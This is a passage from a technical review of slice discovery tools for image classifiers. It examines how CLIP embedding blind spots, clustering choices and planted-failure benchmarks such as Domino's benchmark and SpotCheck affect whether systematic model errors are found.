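The description still fails because every photograph in the slice is bright, compared with 90% of all the mug photographs, so the difference between the averages points towards brightness. A developer who relied on the description would conclude that the classifier performs poorly in good light, but would have an excellent chance of finding the real cause by looking at the 150 images.

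This could happen in practice because real models often have several weaknesses. Eyuboglu and colleagues point out that a trained model may fail on coherent groups besides the planted one. Their simulated models make random errors outside the planted slice, which removes this indirect clue. The bound therefore fits the simulated models better than trained ones.

### When the embedding represents the difference weakly

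An embedding model may represent a difference weakly rather than not at all. Suppose that no embedding is more than R times as likely among missed mugs with the handle on the left as among other missed mugs. Then the odds of a left handle in any slice of missed mugs are at most R times the odds among all missed mugs, which are 4 to 19 in the second collection. With R = 2, a slice can be at most 30% pure, and 50% purity requires R to be at least 4.75.

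The signal is stronger when the two groups lie further apart relative to the spread within each. Suppose that, along one direction of the embedding space, both groups of missed mugs follow bell curves with the same standard deviation. A tool selects every missed mug more than two standard deviations above the centre of the right-handled group. The next table shows what it would find in the second collection.

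| Distance between the centres, in standard deviations | Left-handled mugs selected, of 200 | Other mugs selected, of 950 | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 22 | 17% |
| 0.5 | 13 | 22 | 38% |
| 1 | 32 | 22 | 59% |
| 2 | 100 | 22 | 82% |
| 3 | 168 | 22 | 89% |

A separation of one standard deviation would be enough for a fairly pure slice, although the slice would leave out most of the affected mugs. But the calculation assumes that the direction of the separation is already known. Both groups of missed mugs have the same label and prediction, so neither can be used to tell the groups apart. A clustering algorithm would not find a gap between them either, because two bell curves with equal spread form a single hump unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. A method that compares missed mugs with found ones, like the one Jain and colleagues use, has a better chance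 of finding the direction, since left handles are more common among the missed mugs.

Averaging can detect weaker signals than clustering can. In the first collection, 95% of the missed mugs and 50% of all mugs have the handle on the left. If left-handle and right-handle mugs are separated by half a standard deviation along some direction in the embedding, the average embedding of the missed mugs shifts by about 0.23 standard deviations in that direction, which is between three and four times the sampling noise. The description could therefore hint at the handle even where clustering by handle would fail. However, an embedding has hundreds of directions and Domino's list has thousands of phrases, so noise in other directions could still make an unrelated phrase match better.

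**Compression** by principal component analysis (PCA), as in Domino, can remove a signal that adds little to the variance. If a share π of the images has a property, and the centres of the groups with and without it are a distance D apart, the property adds π(1 − π)D² to the variance along the line between the centres. That is 0.25D² for a property that half the images have and about 0.05D² for one that 5% have. At the same distance, the rarer property adds about a fifth as much variance, so PCA is more likely to discard the direction that separates its two groups.

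Plumb and colleagues tested their tool, PlaneSpot, with different ways of compressing the same activations. They measured the discovery rate, the share of a model's known failure slices that a tool's output covers. On synthetic pictures, the rate was 0.70 when principal component analysis reduced the activations to two dimensions and 0.85 when scvis did. On photographs, the rate was 0.33 with principal component analysis and 0.48 with scvis. Keeping more dimensions did not necessarily help, since scvis with 16 dimensions reached only 0.53 on the synthetic pictures. Compression can discard the difference that sets a failure slice apart or the variation that would hide that difference.

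Domino's phrase list also limits the descriptions it can give. None of its phrases for ImageNet describes a mug with its handle on the left, so Domino would not produce that description even with a perfect image embedding.

Adding the right phrase may not be enough, because CLIP can fail to match an image with a phrase even when the image embedding contains the relevant information. Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh (2025), in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, studied scenes with two objects, such as an orange square and a blue triangle. On three synthetic datasets, CLIP chose the correct caption over one with the colours swapped between 50% and 56% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. Yet linear classifiers trained on the image embeddings could tell which object had which attribute with 95% to 99% accuracy on combinations they had not seen in training.

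The image embeddings therefore contained the information, but CLIP failed to match them to the right text. Koishigarina and colleagues confirmed this by applying a learned linear transformation to the text embeddings, which improved the matching without changing the encoders. A slice discovery method might separate such images and then describe them wrongly. But the linear classifiers' accuracy does not show that clustering would find the same groups, because the classifiers learned from labelled examples of the attribute, which a slice discovery method doesn't have.

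The study did not cover spatial relations, which are closer to the mug example. *Grad-ECLIP* (2025) produces heat maps of the image regions that influence a match between an image and a text. Adding a location word such as "left" to the text did not make the maps better at picking out the intended object. Even if the image embedding represents which side of the mug the handle is on, a phrase that names the side may have little effect on the match.

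### How often a difference is completely absent

Theory and small experiments show that an embedding can omit a difference almost entirely. Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023) prove in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* that, under idealised conditions, training on pairs recovers the factors that both members of a pair share and leaves out the rest. They also trained encoders on computer-generated scenes with captions that named the object's shape and position and, less reliably, its colour. The captions never mentioned the object's rotation, the spotlight's position or the background colour, and the image embeddings mostly discarded these three factors, regardless of how many dimensions the embeddings had.

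Rotation is closely analogous to the handle example, since turning a mug moves its handle to the other side. Cai and colleagues also found, in photographs of real objects whose properties varied independently, that properties were hard to predict from the embeddings when the captions omitted them or usually replaced them with random values. *Factorized Contrastive Learning* (2023) likewise argues that standard training on pairs of modalities misses useful information that only one modality contains.

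However, the captions in these experiments always left out a property, and little else in the scenes indicated it. When either condition failed, the embeddings captured some of the information. In the scenes that Daunhawer and colleagues generated, the captions named the colour from randomly chosen palettes, and sufficiently large embeddings still encoded it. In a second dataset that Cai and colleagues used, colour depended partly on position, and captions that mentioned only shape and position made the colour partly predictable.

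The proofs also assume that the factors vary continuously. Daunhawer and colleagues found that their text encoder kept a good deal of information about which of five kinds of phrasing a caption used, even though the images did not contain that information. They attribute this to phrasing being a discrete factor. Which side a handle is on is also discrete, so the proofs may not apply to it.

CLIP's web captions probably mention almost every property that people have a word for. Stereotypes were the least-mentioned group of concepts that Cai and colleagues counted, yet an average of 0.0003% of LAION-400M's captions, or about 1,200 of 400 million, named each one. They caution that an average above zero does not rule out individual concepts that no caption names, and nobody knows how many mentions an encoder needs to represent a concept.

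None of these works measures how often CLIP's embeddings omit a difference entirely. The evidence suggests that this is uncommon for properties people write about, and that weak representation is more common. The bound is best read as a worst case, and it matters most for differences that captions rarely mention and that vary independently of everything captions do mention.

A tool's failure to find a slice is also poor evidence that its embedding does not represent the difference. Plumb and colleagues found that all the tools they tested tended to merge several true failure slices into one. They examined ten cases in which PlaneSpot did this especially often, to check whether its representation had mixed the slices. In eight, a person could easily see the slices as separate groups in the two-dimensional plot, so the clustering had merged slices that the representation kept separate.

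### Differences that cause no errors in the data

A developer can also miss a failure because the labelled data contain no example of it. Suppose every patient with a collapsed lung in a dataset has a chest drain and no other patient does. A classifier that only detects drains makes no mistakes on that dataset, so a slice discovery tool has no errors to group, even if its embedding represents drains perfectly.

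In the correlation slices of Eyuboglu and colleagues, the label and the accompanying feature disagree in fewer images as their correlation rises. If each occurs in half of the images, a correlation of α means that they disagree in a share (1 − α)/2 of the images. This is 10% at a correlation of 0.8, the strongest they used, and zero at a correlation of 1. Eyuboglu and colleagues also assume that the training, validation and test data come from the same distribution, so at a correlation of 1 the test set would not contain such images either.

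The problem can arise even when the correlation is well short of perfect. If the two concepts disagree on one image in 1,000, a random set of 1,000 labelled images has a 37% chance of containing no such image. A set of about 3,000 has a 95% chance of containing at least one, but a single error on such an image would look like any other mistake.

A model does not always fail on cases missing from its training data. Plumb and colleagues tried to create failures in models that detect squares by leaving certain combinations of features out of the training pictures, such as striped squares next to orange text. The models did not do significantly worse on the omitted combinations in any of the 50 configurations, probably because the remaining pictures gave them no reason to learn anything other than squares. Under concept ambiguity, by contrast, a model may learn either of two concepts, and only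 images on which the two disagree can show which one it learned. A better embedding of the existing images cannot replace such images, so a developer has to collect them or generate them, as Wiles and colleagues do.

Even with complete data, a model's errors can have more than one correct description. Suppose a classifier misses every mug that is striped or has its handle on the left, and no others. One description divides these errors into all mugs with the handle on the left and striped mugs with the handle on the right. Another divides them into all striped mugs and plain mugs with the handle on the left. Plumb and colleagues show that, under the strictest scoring, a tool that returned one description would have a discovery rate of zero if the benchmark used the other as its answer. They therefore chose planted failures for which this could not happen, but a developer auditing a real model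 can't rule it out.

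## Experiments with planted failures

When a tool audits an ordinary model, nobody knows which failures the tool has missed. To test for misses, experimenters can build a failure slice into a model (a planted failure) and check whether the tool returns it. Eyuboglu and colleagues did this with photographs and medical data, and Plumb and colleagues with computer-generated pictures and photographs.

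### Domino's benchmark

The benchmark published with Domino has 1,235 settings. Each combines a labelled dataset, a model trained on it and a record of which inputs belong to the planted slice. There are three types of slice:

- A rare slice is a subclass that makes up only 1% to 10% of its class, so it has little influence on training.
- A correlation slice contains the inputs whose label disagrees with a feature that usually accompanies it, such as people who wear glasses but no necktie. The correlation ranges from 0.2 to 0.8.
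- A noisy-label slice is a subclass in which 1% to 30% of the labels are wrong.

Correlation slices are the closest to concept ambiguity, because the label and the feature correlated with it are both concepts that fit most of the training data. These slices make up 57% of the benchmark.

| Data | Rare | Correlation | Noisy label | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | 177 | 520 | 287 | 984 |
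| Chest X-rays | 15 | 176 | 30 | 221 |
| Recordings of brain activity | 10 | 10 | 10 | 30 |
| All | 202 | 706 | 327 | 1,235 |

For the image settings, Eyuboglu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a small standard image classifier. They kept a setting only if the model did worse on the planted slice. They also tested the tools on simulated models in 1,603 settings. The tools often scored higher on the simulated models, which have no competing weaknesses and usually fail more sharply on the planted slice.

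A tool finds slices in one part of the data and applies them to another, where the evaluator computes precision-at-10 for the returned slice that best matches the planted one. Domino identified 36% of the slices in the 1,235 settings, while earlier tools identified no more than 23%. The paper does not give the precision required to count a slice as identified, so the 36% is more useful for comparing tools than for estimating how often a developer would recognise a failure.

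For photographs, Eyuboglu and colleagues also checked whether Domino's phrases named the planted slice. They accepted synonyms from WordNet, a database that groups English words by meaning.

| Slice type | Correct name ranked first | Correct name in the top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Rare | 34.7% | 57.4% |
| Correlation | 41.0% | 55.4% |
| Noisy label | 39.0% | 48.7% |

These are good results for a list of 10,000 phrases. A developer who reads ten phrases per slice will see the right one about half the time, but still has to pick it out from the other nine.

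Domino can also name a slice correctly when the group it finds is poor. In only 45 of the 520 correlation settings with photographs, Domino listed the exact name among its top five phrases and at least 80% of the slice's 25 top-ranked images belonged to the planted slice. In most of the settings where Domino listed the right name, the share was probably below 80%. CLIP may represent glasses well enough for Domino to return the word "glasses" for a group that includes many people whom the model classified correctly.

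Precision-at-10 also does not penalise a slice for being too narrow. Plumb and colleagues looked at three of Domino's published examples, in which the planted slices were people wearing glasses, people with brown hair and smiling people. Domino returned images of men with glasses, women with brown hair and smiling women. All of these images could count as correct, but a developer might conclude from them that the model has a gender bias.

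### The confusion matrix as a rival

Eyuboglu and colleagues included a baseline that uses no embedding and returns the cells of the confusion matrix as its slices. This baseline beat Domino's mixture model on correlation slices in photographs, and it also did well on those in the X-rays and brain recordings.

This is probably because a model that relies on the accompanying feature makes most of its errors inside the correlation slice. Suppose the label and the feature disagree on 10% of the images, and the model is wrong on half of those but on only 1% of the rest. About 85% of its errors then fall in the slice, regardless of which embedding a tool uses.

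Eyuboglu and colleagues conclude that inspecting the confusion matrix may be enough when the correlation is strong. A high score on a correlation slice is therefore weak evidence that the embedding represents the competing concept, and the benchmark's headline figure depends heavily on such slices. However, the confusion matrix only groups the errors, and a person still has to notice the glasses.

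The result was different for rare and noisy-label slices. With photographs, Domino's mixture model reached an average precision-at-10 of 0.639, about twice that of GEORGE, the next-best method. All the methods except the confusion matrix used the same CLIP embeddings, so this gap comes from the grouping algorithm. The confusion matrix, which uses only labels and predictions, did worse than both, which indicates that the embeddings also helped.

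Later work has used the benchmark without this baseline. In *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, Yu, Zou and colleagues (2026) ran four tools on the 886 publicly available settings. The table gives the average precision-at-10, with their own tool, MCSD, in the last row.

| Tool | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlight | 32.3% | 28.7% | 43.2% |
| Domino | 36.2% | 52.5% | 51.7% |
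| PlaneSpot | 26.1% | 18.1% | 29.4% |
| MCSD | 47.4% | 61.1% | 60.6% |

Domino, PlaneSpot and MCSD all did worse on correlation slices than on noisy-label slices. But the images differed too, since in these settings every correlation slice comes from photographs of celebrities and every other slice from ImageNet. The gap may arise because CLIP separates ImageNet's subclasses better than attributes of faces. The comparison also omits the confusion matrix, so it is unclear whether any of the four tools does better on correlation slices than simply sorting the errors.

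### SpotCheck: pictures with known failures

Plumb and colleagues wanted to know every failure a model had, which is impossible with photographs. Their framework, SpotCheck, draws simple pictures that may contain squares, rectangles, circles and text on a plain or speckled background. The objects vary in size, colour and texture. A ResNet-18 classifies each picture by whether it contains a square.

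They generated 100 configurations, each with its own dataset and model. Six to eight features vary within a dataset, and each model has one to three planted failures. A planted failure is a combination of five to seven features, for example pictures with a speckled background, an orange striped square and some text. They planted each failure by giving the wrong label to every training picture with that combination. The models were almost never right inside the planted failures and were right about 99% of the time outside them, which rules out other sizeable failures.

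Each tool received the test pictures that contain squares and could return up to ten slices. A planted failure counted as discovered if at least 80% of its pictures fell in returned slices that were each at least 80% pure for it. Slices were pooled because a person who sees "zebras with people" and "zebras without people" can combine them. The purity requirement is strict so that the slices are useful to a person. Plumb and colleagues note that in GEORGE's own published results, sometimes only one image in seven belonged to the true slice, which was better than chance but probably of little help to a user.

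They compared PlaneSpot, Spotlight and Domino with Barlow, a tool that Singla and colleagues published in 2021. Barlow fits a decision tree to the features of a network trained to resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs. The next table gives the average discovery rates and the results of two later experiments on photographs.

| Tool | SpotCheck pictures | COCO photographs | Photographs of birds |
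|---|---|---|---|
| PlaneSpot | 0.88 | 0.48 | 0.61 |
| Spotlight | 0.79 | 0.14 | 0.56 |
| Domino | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.57 |
| Barlow | 0.43 | 0.09 | 0.39 |
| Required purity and coverage | 80% and 80% | 50% and 50% | 50% and 30% |

On SpotCheck, false alarms were rare. Between 2% and 9% of the returned slices matched no planted failure.

In some configurations, the planted failures are so severe that a tool could find them with little help from the embedding. Suppose a model has one planted failure, covering a sixteenth of the pictures with squares, and misses all of those squares and 1% of the others. The planted failure then accounts for about 87% of the misses, so a plain list of the misses would count as a discovery. With a second planted failure of the same size, each accounts for only about 47% of the misses, and a tool needs more information to separate them. Every tool's discovery rate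 did fall as the number of planted failures rose. Plumb and colleagues point out that Domino's benchmark planted only one failure per model and may therefore have been too optimistic.

The rates also benefit from tuning that a developer could not do, because Plumb and colleagues chose each tool's main setting using 20 other configurations whose failures they knew. On those configurations, Spotlight's discovery rate was 0.88 when its region had to cover at least 1% or 2% of the data, but 0.49 at 0.5% and 0.48 at 4%. PlaneSpot's rate was 0.95 with the best weight on the audited model's confidence, but 0.57 with no weight on it, when the tool used the representation alone.

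### From drawn pictures to photographs

COCO is a collection of photographs with labels for 80 kinds of object. Plumb and colleagues trained models on it to detect animals, vehicles or furniture. They again planted failures, such as "zebras" or "elephants with people", by mislabeling training images. Every tool's discovery rate was much lower than on SpotCheck, despite the looser thresholds.

Some of the drop may come from the test rather than the tools. Models trained on photographs probably have natural failures as well, and the benchmark doesn't count finding them. Planting failures was also less reliable. Of 90 models, 65 learned all their intended failures, and the experimenters dropped the other 25. Models were less likely to learn failures that combined two objects, so the remaining models had a larger share of simple failures, which may have favoured tools that are good at finding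 them.

The tools' ranking also changed between benchmarks, so a tool's rank on one is evidently a poor guide to its rank on another. Spotlight beat Domino on drawn pictures but fell far behind it on COCO. Plumb and colleagues attribute this partly to CLIP being better suited to photographs. Domino even beat PlaneSpot on COCO models with a single planted failure defined by one object. PlaneSpot came last in the tests Yu and colleagues ran on Domino's benchmark.

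Three of SpotCheck's findings held on COCO: clustering in two dimensions works, failures are harder to find when a model has more of them, and specific failures are harder to find than broad ones. COCO's labels could not be used to test failures that depend on features such as an object's texture, so the findings about features, which bear most directly on blind spots, come only from the drawn pictures.

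### Failures defined by position

One SpotCheck feature is relative position, meaning whether the square is above or below the horizontal centreline of the picture. All four tools were less likely to find a planted failure if its definition included this feature.

This fits the idea that embeddings represent location poorly, but CLIP cannot be the whole explanation, because PlaneSpot and Spotlight read the audited model's own activations. Those activations must contain some information about position if the model's answers depend on it. The architecture may contribute to the problem. A ResNet-18 averages its features over the whole picture just before the layer these tools read, which can make the signal for an object's location weaker than those for colour or texture.

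SpotCheck's rules may also have weakened the effect. When a model has several planted failures, any two must differ in at least two features that both definitions mention. If one involves squares in the upper half and the other squares in the lower half, they must also differ in another feature, such as background colour. A tool that cannot detect position could still use the background to tell them apart. A failure that differed from the others only in position would be a harder test.

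SpotCheck also defines position narrowly, as where one object lies in the frame. This leaves out how two objects are arranged and which way an object faces. The result is a reason to suspect that tools will struggle with failures like the left-handled mugs, but the experiments did not include a planted failure of that kind.

### Why the comparison between tools does not isolate the embedding

Plumb and colleagues also found that the choice of features mattered more for Domino and Barlow, which use an external representation, than for PlaneSpot and Spotlight, which use the audited model's own. The tools differ in almost every other respect too, so this result doesn't show that external embeddings have blind spots that the audited model's activations lack.

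| Tool | Representation | Compression | Method of grouping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | CLIP | Principal component analysis, to 128 dimensions | Gaussian mixture over embeddings, labels and predictions |
| Barlow | A separate, robustly trained network | None | Decision tree |
| Spotlight | The audited model | None | One Gaussian region of high loss at a time |
| PlaneSpot | The audited model | scvis, to two dimensions | Gaussian mixture over position in the plane and confidence |

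Barlow shows the difficulty most clearly. It had the lowest discovery rate on SpotCheck, and Plumb and colleagues attribute much of this to its decision tree, which can only split the data on one feature of the representation at a time. If a tree handles some combinations of features better than others, Barlow would be sensitive to the choice of features even with a perfect representation. Barlow also uses a network other than CLIP, so its results provide little evidence about CLIP's blind spots.

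It is also hard to tell why Domino missed the failures it did. Of the pictures in those failures, 36% were in slices that merged several planted failures and 24% were in slices with too many pictures from outside any planted failure. Either problem could come from a blind spot in the embedding or from poor clustering. Plumb and colleagues checked only PlaneSpot's representation for blind spots, so it is unclear whether CLIP's embedding separated the failures that Domino merged.

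Planting failures this way also favors tools that use the audited model. A network has to detect the combination of orange striped squares and a speckled background to learn the opposite label for it, so its activations will separate those pictures from the rest. Natural failures on rare inputs may not give these tools the same advantage. Plumb and colleagues call it an open question whether planted failures of this kind resemble natural ones.

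Flipping only some of the labels in each planted slice did not work well enough to replace flipping all of them. When the experimenters flipped half, 36 of 50 models learned the intended failures. When they flipped 30%, the highest rate in Domino's benchmark, only five did. To isolate the effect of the embedding, an experimenter has to change only the embedding and keep the algorithm and planted failures fixed. Plumb and colleagues did this in a separate test, and Domino's discovery rate on SpotCheck rose when it used the audited model's activations.

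### Slices that already have names

To score a tool, an evaluator needs to know which images belong to the planted slice, and the easiest way is to use existing labels. Eyuboglu and colleagues took their slices from ImageNet's class hierarchy, the 40 attributes recorded for each celebrity photograph, and the annotations of their medical datasets. They consider this an advantage because a slice defined by a meaningful annotation is certain to be coherent.

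The drawback is that every such slice is defined by a property that somebody had already labeled. People are likely to mention many of these properties in captions too, so CLIP should represent them comparatively well. A difference that nobody thought to label, such as the direction of a mug's handle, is more likely to be a blind spot of CLIP and less likely to appear in the benchmark.

For ImageNet, the overlap with CLIP's training data is direct. Radford and colleagues collected CLIP's training pairs by searching for texts that contained any of 500,000 queries, including every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia and every concept in WordNet. ImageNet's classes are WordNet concepts, so the name of any slice taken from its hierarchy was also a search term. The common Wikipedia words in Domino's phrase list for ImageNet were very probably search terms as well.

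One of the two X-ray embeddings also had an advantage in representing the kind of property that defined the planted slices. The slices came from a dataset annotated for 14 conditions. Eyuboglu and colleagues trained the embedding's image encoder to match the output of a fixed text encoder, whose weights came from CheXBert, a model built to extract such findings from radiology reports.

Planting failures that involve properties with common names doesn't guarantee success, as Domino's score of 36% shows. CLIP can still have trouble representing such a property in a particular dataset. The successes show that an embedding trained on text can reveal failures of this kind, but because of this selection they probably overestimate how well it would do on a random sample of real failures. The naming scores are even more biased, since nobody can test whether a tool names a slice correctly unless the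 slice has a name.

SpotCheck avoids part of the problem because the experimenters generated the features themselves, so they could include position and texture whether or not any dataset records them. But each feature still has an ordinary name, and the pictures don't look like most of CLIP's training data. If Domino fails on such a picture, the cause could be the feature or the drawing style.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

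Recent papers acknowledge the problem more often than they solve it. *HiBug2* (2025), which describes a tool that searches combinations of tags, notes in its appendix that the field has no standard evaluation and that failure slices "have no ground truths". It also reports that repairing one slice improved performance on others that shared a tag with it. If several slices can stem from one weakness, the number of planted failures a tool finds may not match the number of faults a developer would need to fix.

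Many evaluations still use failures that are already well known. *CB-SLICE* reports its main results on recovering known biases. *SPELUNKA* (2026) presents a tool for finding associations that nobody anticipated, but one of its main tests uses Waterbirds, a standard dataset in which the type of bird correlates with a land or water background. The tool extracted "water", "ocean", "trees" and "forest" from the images without access to the labels. This is a fair check that the tool works at all, but these backgrounds are among the easiest to caption.

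In medical imaging, *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) plants the same three types of failure as Domino's benchmark. For rare slices, a representation built only from metadata reached an average precision-at-10 of 0.909. This high score suggests that the metadata nearly determined which cases belonged to the slice. The experiment shows that metadata is useful where it exists, but it cannot show how well a tool would find failures that the metadata doesn't record.

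Yu and colleagues criticise benchmarks based on existing labels directly, on the grounds that such labels may leave out some of a model's failures. They propose a measure of coherence that needs no labels. It links every image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding space and then counts how many of these links stay inside a slice:

MC(S) = (1/|S|) Σ qᵢⱼ,

where the sum runs over all pairs of images in slice S, and qᵢⱼ is 1 if image j is among the nearest neighbours of image i and 0 otherwise. A slice whose members are mostly one another's neighbours gets a high score.

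The coherence score does not need labels, but it shares the blind spots of the embedding, which comes from a pretrained CLIP-style model. MCSD searches for slices that score well on this measure, so its high scores are partly a result of its design. Yu and colleagues support the measure by showing that it ranks the four tools in nearly the same order as precision. But they computed precision from the existing labels of ImageNet and the celebrity photographs, so the agreement may not extend to unlabeled properties.

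*Detecting Systematic Weaknesses in Vision Models along Predefined Human-Understandable Dimensions* (2025) instead sets the quality of the representation by hand. It uses a table of 200,000 artificial samples with nine binary properties. Each property has a true value and a simulated CLIP label, and the quality of these labels ranges from good to bad across the properties. The experimenters plant weak slices according to the true values, so they can measure how bad labelling affects the search even for poorly labelled properties. Because the samples are not images, the test cannot show which real properties CLIP would label poorly.

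The object-detection benchmark by Zhang et al. departs most clearly from existing labels, because three researchers defined its slices after studying the errors of real models. Its slices still have to be describable in words, and it was not designed around CLIP's weaknesses. None of these benchmarks plants a failure on a visible difference that CLIP is known to represent poorly, which would test more directly whether Domino or a similar tool can find such a failure.

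## Experiments that change only the embedding

Changing only the embedding is the closest existing test of whether an embedding's blind spots make a tool miss failures. If the tool then finds more of the planted failures, the old embedding represented some of them too weakly for the tool's algorithm to use.

Changing only the embedding does not fully isolate its effect. Domino uses the weight γ to balance the errors against the embedding, and the same γ can give a different balance when a new embedding separates the groups more or less sharply. An embedding could therefore look poor only because γ suits a different one. When Plumb and colleagues tuned Domino with CLIP embeddings, its discovery rate was 0.48 at γ = 5, 0.72 at γ = 10 and 0.60 at γ = 20.

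### Embeddings trained with and without text

Eyuboglu and colleagues ran Domino's mixture model on several embeddings of the same data. For photographs, they compared CLIP with two other image networks: BiT, which was trained on labelled pictures without captions, and a ResNet-50 with random weights. They also tried the audited classifier's own activations, but only for trained models, since simulated models have none. The table gives the main results for simulated models.

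| Data | Embedding | Trained with text | Mean precision-at-10 | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | CLIP | Yes | 0.570 | 0.554 to 0.586 |
| Photographs | BiT | No | about 0.48 | |
| Photographs | ResNet-50 with random weights | No | about 0.34 | |
| Chest X-rays | ConVIRT | Yes | 0.765 | 0.747 to 0.784 |
| Chest X-rays | BiT | No | 0.695 | 0.674 to 0.716 |
| Brain recordings | CLIP-style model | Yes | 0.697 | 0.605 to 0.784 |
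| Brain recordings | Seizure classifier | No | 0.532 | 0.459 to 0.608 |

The untrained network's score is a more useful baseline than zero because Domino still received the labels and predictions, and even random weights preserve crude differences such as brightness. BiT's improvement over that baseline was about three fifths of CLIP's.

With trained models, Eyuboglu and colleagues found no difference between CLIP and BiT on photographs. The models' other weaknesses may hide a modest advantage for CLIP. But this result is the more relevant one, because developers audit trained models. It gives no reason to think that training an embedding on captions helps to group errors in photographs. Domino still needs an embedding trained on captions to describe the groups in words, so it can't use BiT for that step.

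BiT's training also depended on language, because it learned from categories that people had named, and the rare and noisy-label slices in photographs are ImageNet categories too. Training on captions or category names does little to make a network represent which way a mug's handle points. If two embeddings share a blind spot, swapping one for the other won't expose it, so a tie doesn't show that either is complete. The audited classifiers may also miss the handle's direction, because Eyuboglu and colleagues randomly mirrored the training photographs, which tends to make a network ignore the difference between left and right.

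ConVIRT's seven-point advantage over BiT on X-rays may come from training on radiologists' reports or simply from training on X-rays. BiT is a general-purpose image network, whereas Eyuboglu and colleagues used the ConVIRT method to train a network on X-rays paired with reports. Those X-rays came from the same collection as the benchmark, but from different patients. A network trained on X-rays without text would help to separate the two explanations, but the comparison with simulated models did not include one. It also did not include the general-purpose CLIP, so it did not test the expectation that CLIP represents X-rays poorly.

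The comparison on brain recordings comes closer to isolating the effect of the text. Both networks trained on such recordings, but only the CLIP-style model learned from neurologists' reports, and it scored 17 points higher. It also learned to classify seizures, although that task contributed only a tenth of its training loss. However, the comparison covered only 30 settings, and the confidence intervals just overlap. In the three examples that Eyuboglu and colleagues show, the planted slice was young patients, and Domino described it with reports that mentioned the patient's young age, so the text named the property that defined the slice.

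Eyuboglu and colleagues also found that rare slices were generally harder to discover than the other types, whichever embedding they used. They attribute this to the small number of examples, which a better embedding cannot increase. But the pattern may depend on which settings are tested, since Domino did better on rare slices than on correlation slices when Yu and colleagues ran it on the public part of the benchmark.

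### The audited model's own activations

On photographs, the audited classifier's activations scored nearly 15 points lower than CLIP and BiT. Their gap with CLIP was much smaller on correlation slices. Similarly, on X-rays, the activations did worst on rare and noisy-label slices but about as well as the text-trained embeddings on correlation slices. This would make sense if the activations reflect whatever the classifier relies on but often fail to separate rare subclasses. Jain and colleagues also report that their method worked less well in the audited model's own embedding space.

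Plumb and colleagues got the opposite result on SpotCheck's drawn pictures. They kept Domino's clustering method and replaced CLIP with the audited model's activations.

| Tool and embedding | Discovery rate | Share of returned slices that matched no planted failure |
|---|---|---|
| Domino with CLIP | 0.64 | 0.07 |
| Domino with the audited model's activations | 0.80 | 0.02 |
| Spotlight with the audited model's activations | 0.79 | 0.09 |

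This is good evidence that an embedding can make a tool miss failures. On the same pictures, the same algorithm missed an average of 36% of the planted failures before the swap and 20% after it. The swap also closed the gap in discovery rate between Domino and Spotlight. The remaining 20% need another explanation, such as the algorithm's tendency to merge failures.

Three differences between the studies could explain why they disagree about the activations:

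- The way Plumb and colleagues planted failures forced their models to represent each slice. The rare and noisy-label slices in Domino's benchmark put much less pressure on a model to do so.
- Plumb and colleagues started from pretrained networks, which already represent many visual properties. Eyuboglu and colleagues started from random weights and trained for at most ten epochs, or passes through the data.
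- The drawn pictures look unlike most of the images that CLIP learned from.

Plumb and colleagues favour the last explanation. If they are right, replacing CLIP with the activations should lower Domino's discovery rate on COCO. But they report results for this replacement only on drawn pictures.

### Images, reports and metadata

A tool can also keep the embedding network and change what goes into it. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* does this with chest X-rays, using BioMedCLIP, a CLIP-style model trained on 15 million image-text pairs from scientific sources. The experimenters embedded the X-ray, the radiologist's report and a short text version of the image's metadata, alone or joined together, and grouped the results with Domino's mixture model. They planted three failures:

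- For the correlation failure, a classifier for collapsed lungs learned from data in which support devices, such as tubes, were correlated with the absence of the condition.
- For the rare failure, a classifier for enlarged hearts saw few positive cases from the side, which made up only 2% of its positive training images.
- For the noisy-label failure, a classifier for abnormal findings learned from data with 30% of the labels flipped among positive frontal images.

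They repeated each experiment 100 times with different samples of 1,000 training and 300 test images. The table gives the mean precision-at-10 of the best slice. The last row gives the share of all misclassified images that had the relevant property, which is the share a person would see in a plain list of errors.

| Input to the embedding | Correlation | Rare | Noisy label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image | 0.567 | 0.621 | 0.667 |
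| Image and report | 0.565 | 0.696 | 0.649 |
| Image and metadata | 0.638 | 0.761 | 0.687 |
| Image, report and metadata | 0.568 | 0.742 | 0.513 |
| Report | 0.578 | 0.736 | 0.687 |
| Metadata | 0.538 | 0.909 | 0.364 |
| Report and metadata | 0.551 | 0.852 | 0.744 |
| None (list of errors) | 0.472 | 0.301 | 0.672 |

The rare failure shows that a difference can be hard to find when an embedding also represents many others. A person can easily tell a side view from a front view, yet the image embedding scored only 0.621. The metadata records the view and little about the patient's anatomy, so the view probably accounts for much more of the variation in the metadata embedding. Adding the image to the metadata lowered the score from 0.909 to 0.761, even though the combined embedding still contained everything that the metadata did.

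The noisy-label failure also depended on the view, but the metadata embedding scored only 0.364 on it, far below the plain list of errors. The embedding represented the view in both experiments, so a blind spot cannot explain the low score, and the experimenters attribute it to the clustering. The flipped labels also caused errors on negative cases, and these outnumbered the errors in the planted slice. More than half of the runs with metadata alone produced no valid slice. In a single trial, the experimenters clustered only the misclassified images within each class, and precision more than doubled for every kind of input except metadata alone. This suggests that changing the algorithm can matter as much as changing the embedding.

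The framework's descriptions depend less on the embedding than Domino's do. It looks for words that are more typical of a slice's misclassified images than of correctly classified images from the same class. In the noisy-label experiment, "portable" stood out for every kind of input, and in practice this word indicates a frontal X-ray. A developer could therefore have got a useful clue even from slices no purer than the list of errors. However, this works only if someone has written the word down. The tool then checks each word against the images with BioMedCLIP, which could give a correct word a low score if the image embedding barely represents the property.

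### When the embedding also supplies the score

Yu and colleagues tried different embeddings in MCSD, their tool that searches for slices with a high coherence score. MCSD gives each image i a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢlᵢ + λ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢwⱼqᵢⱼ, subject to Σᵢ wᵢ ≤ αn,

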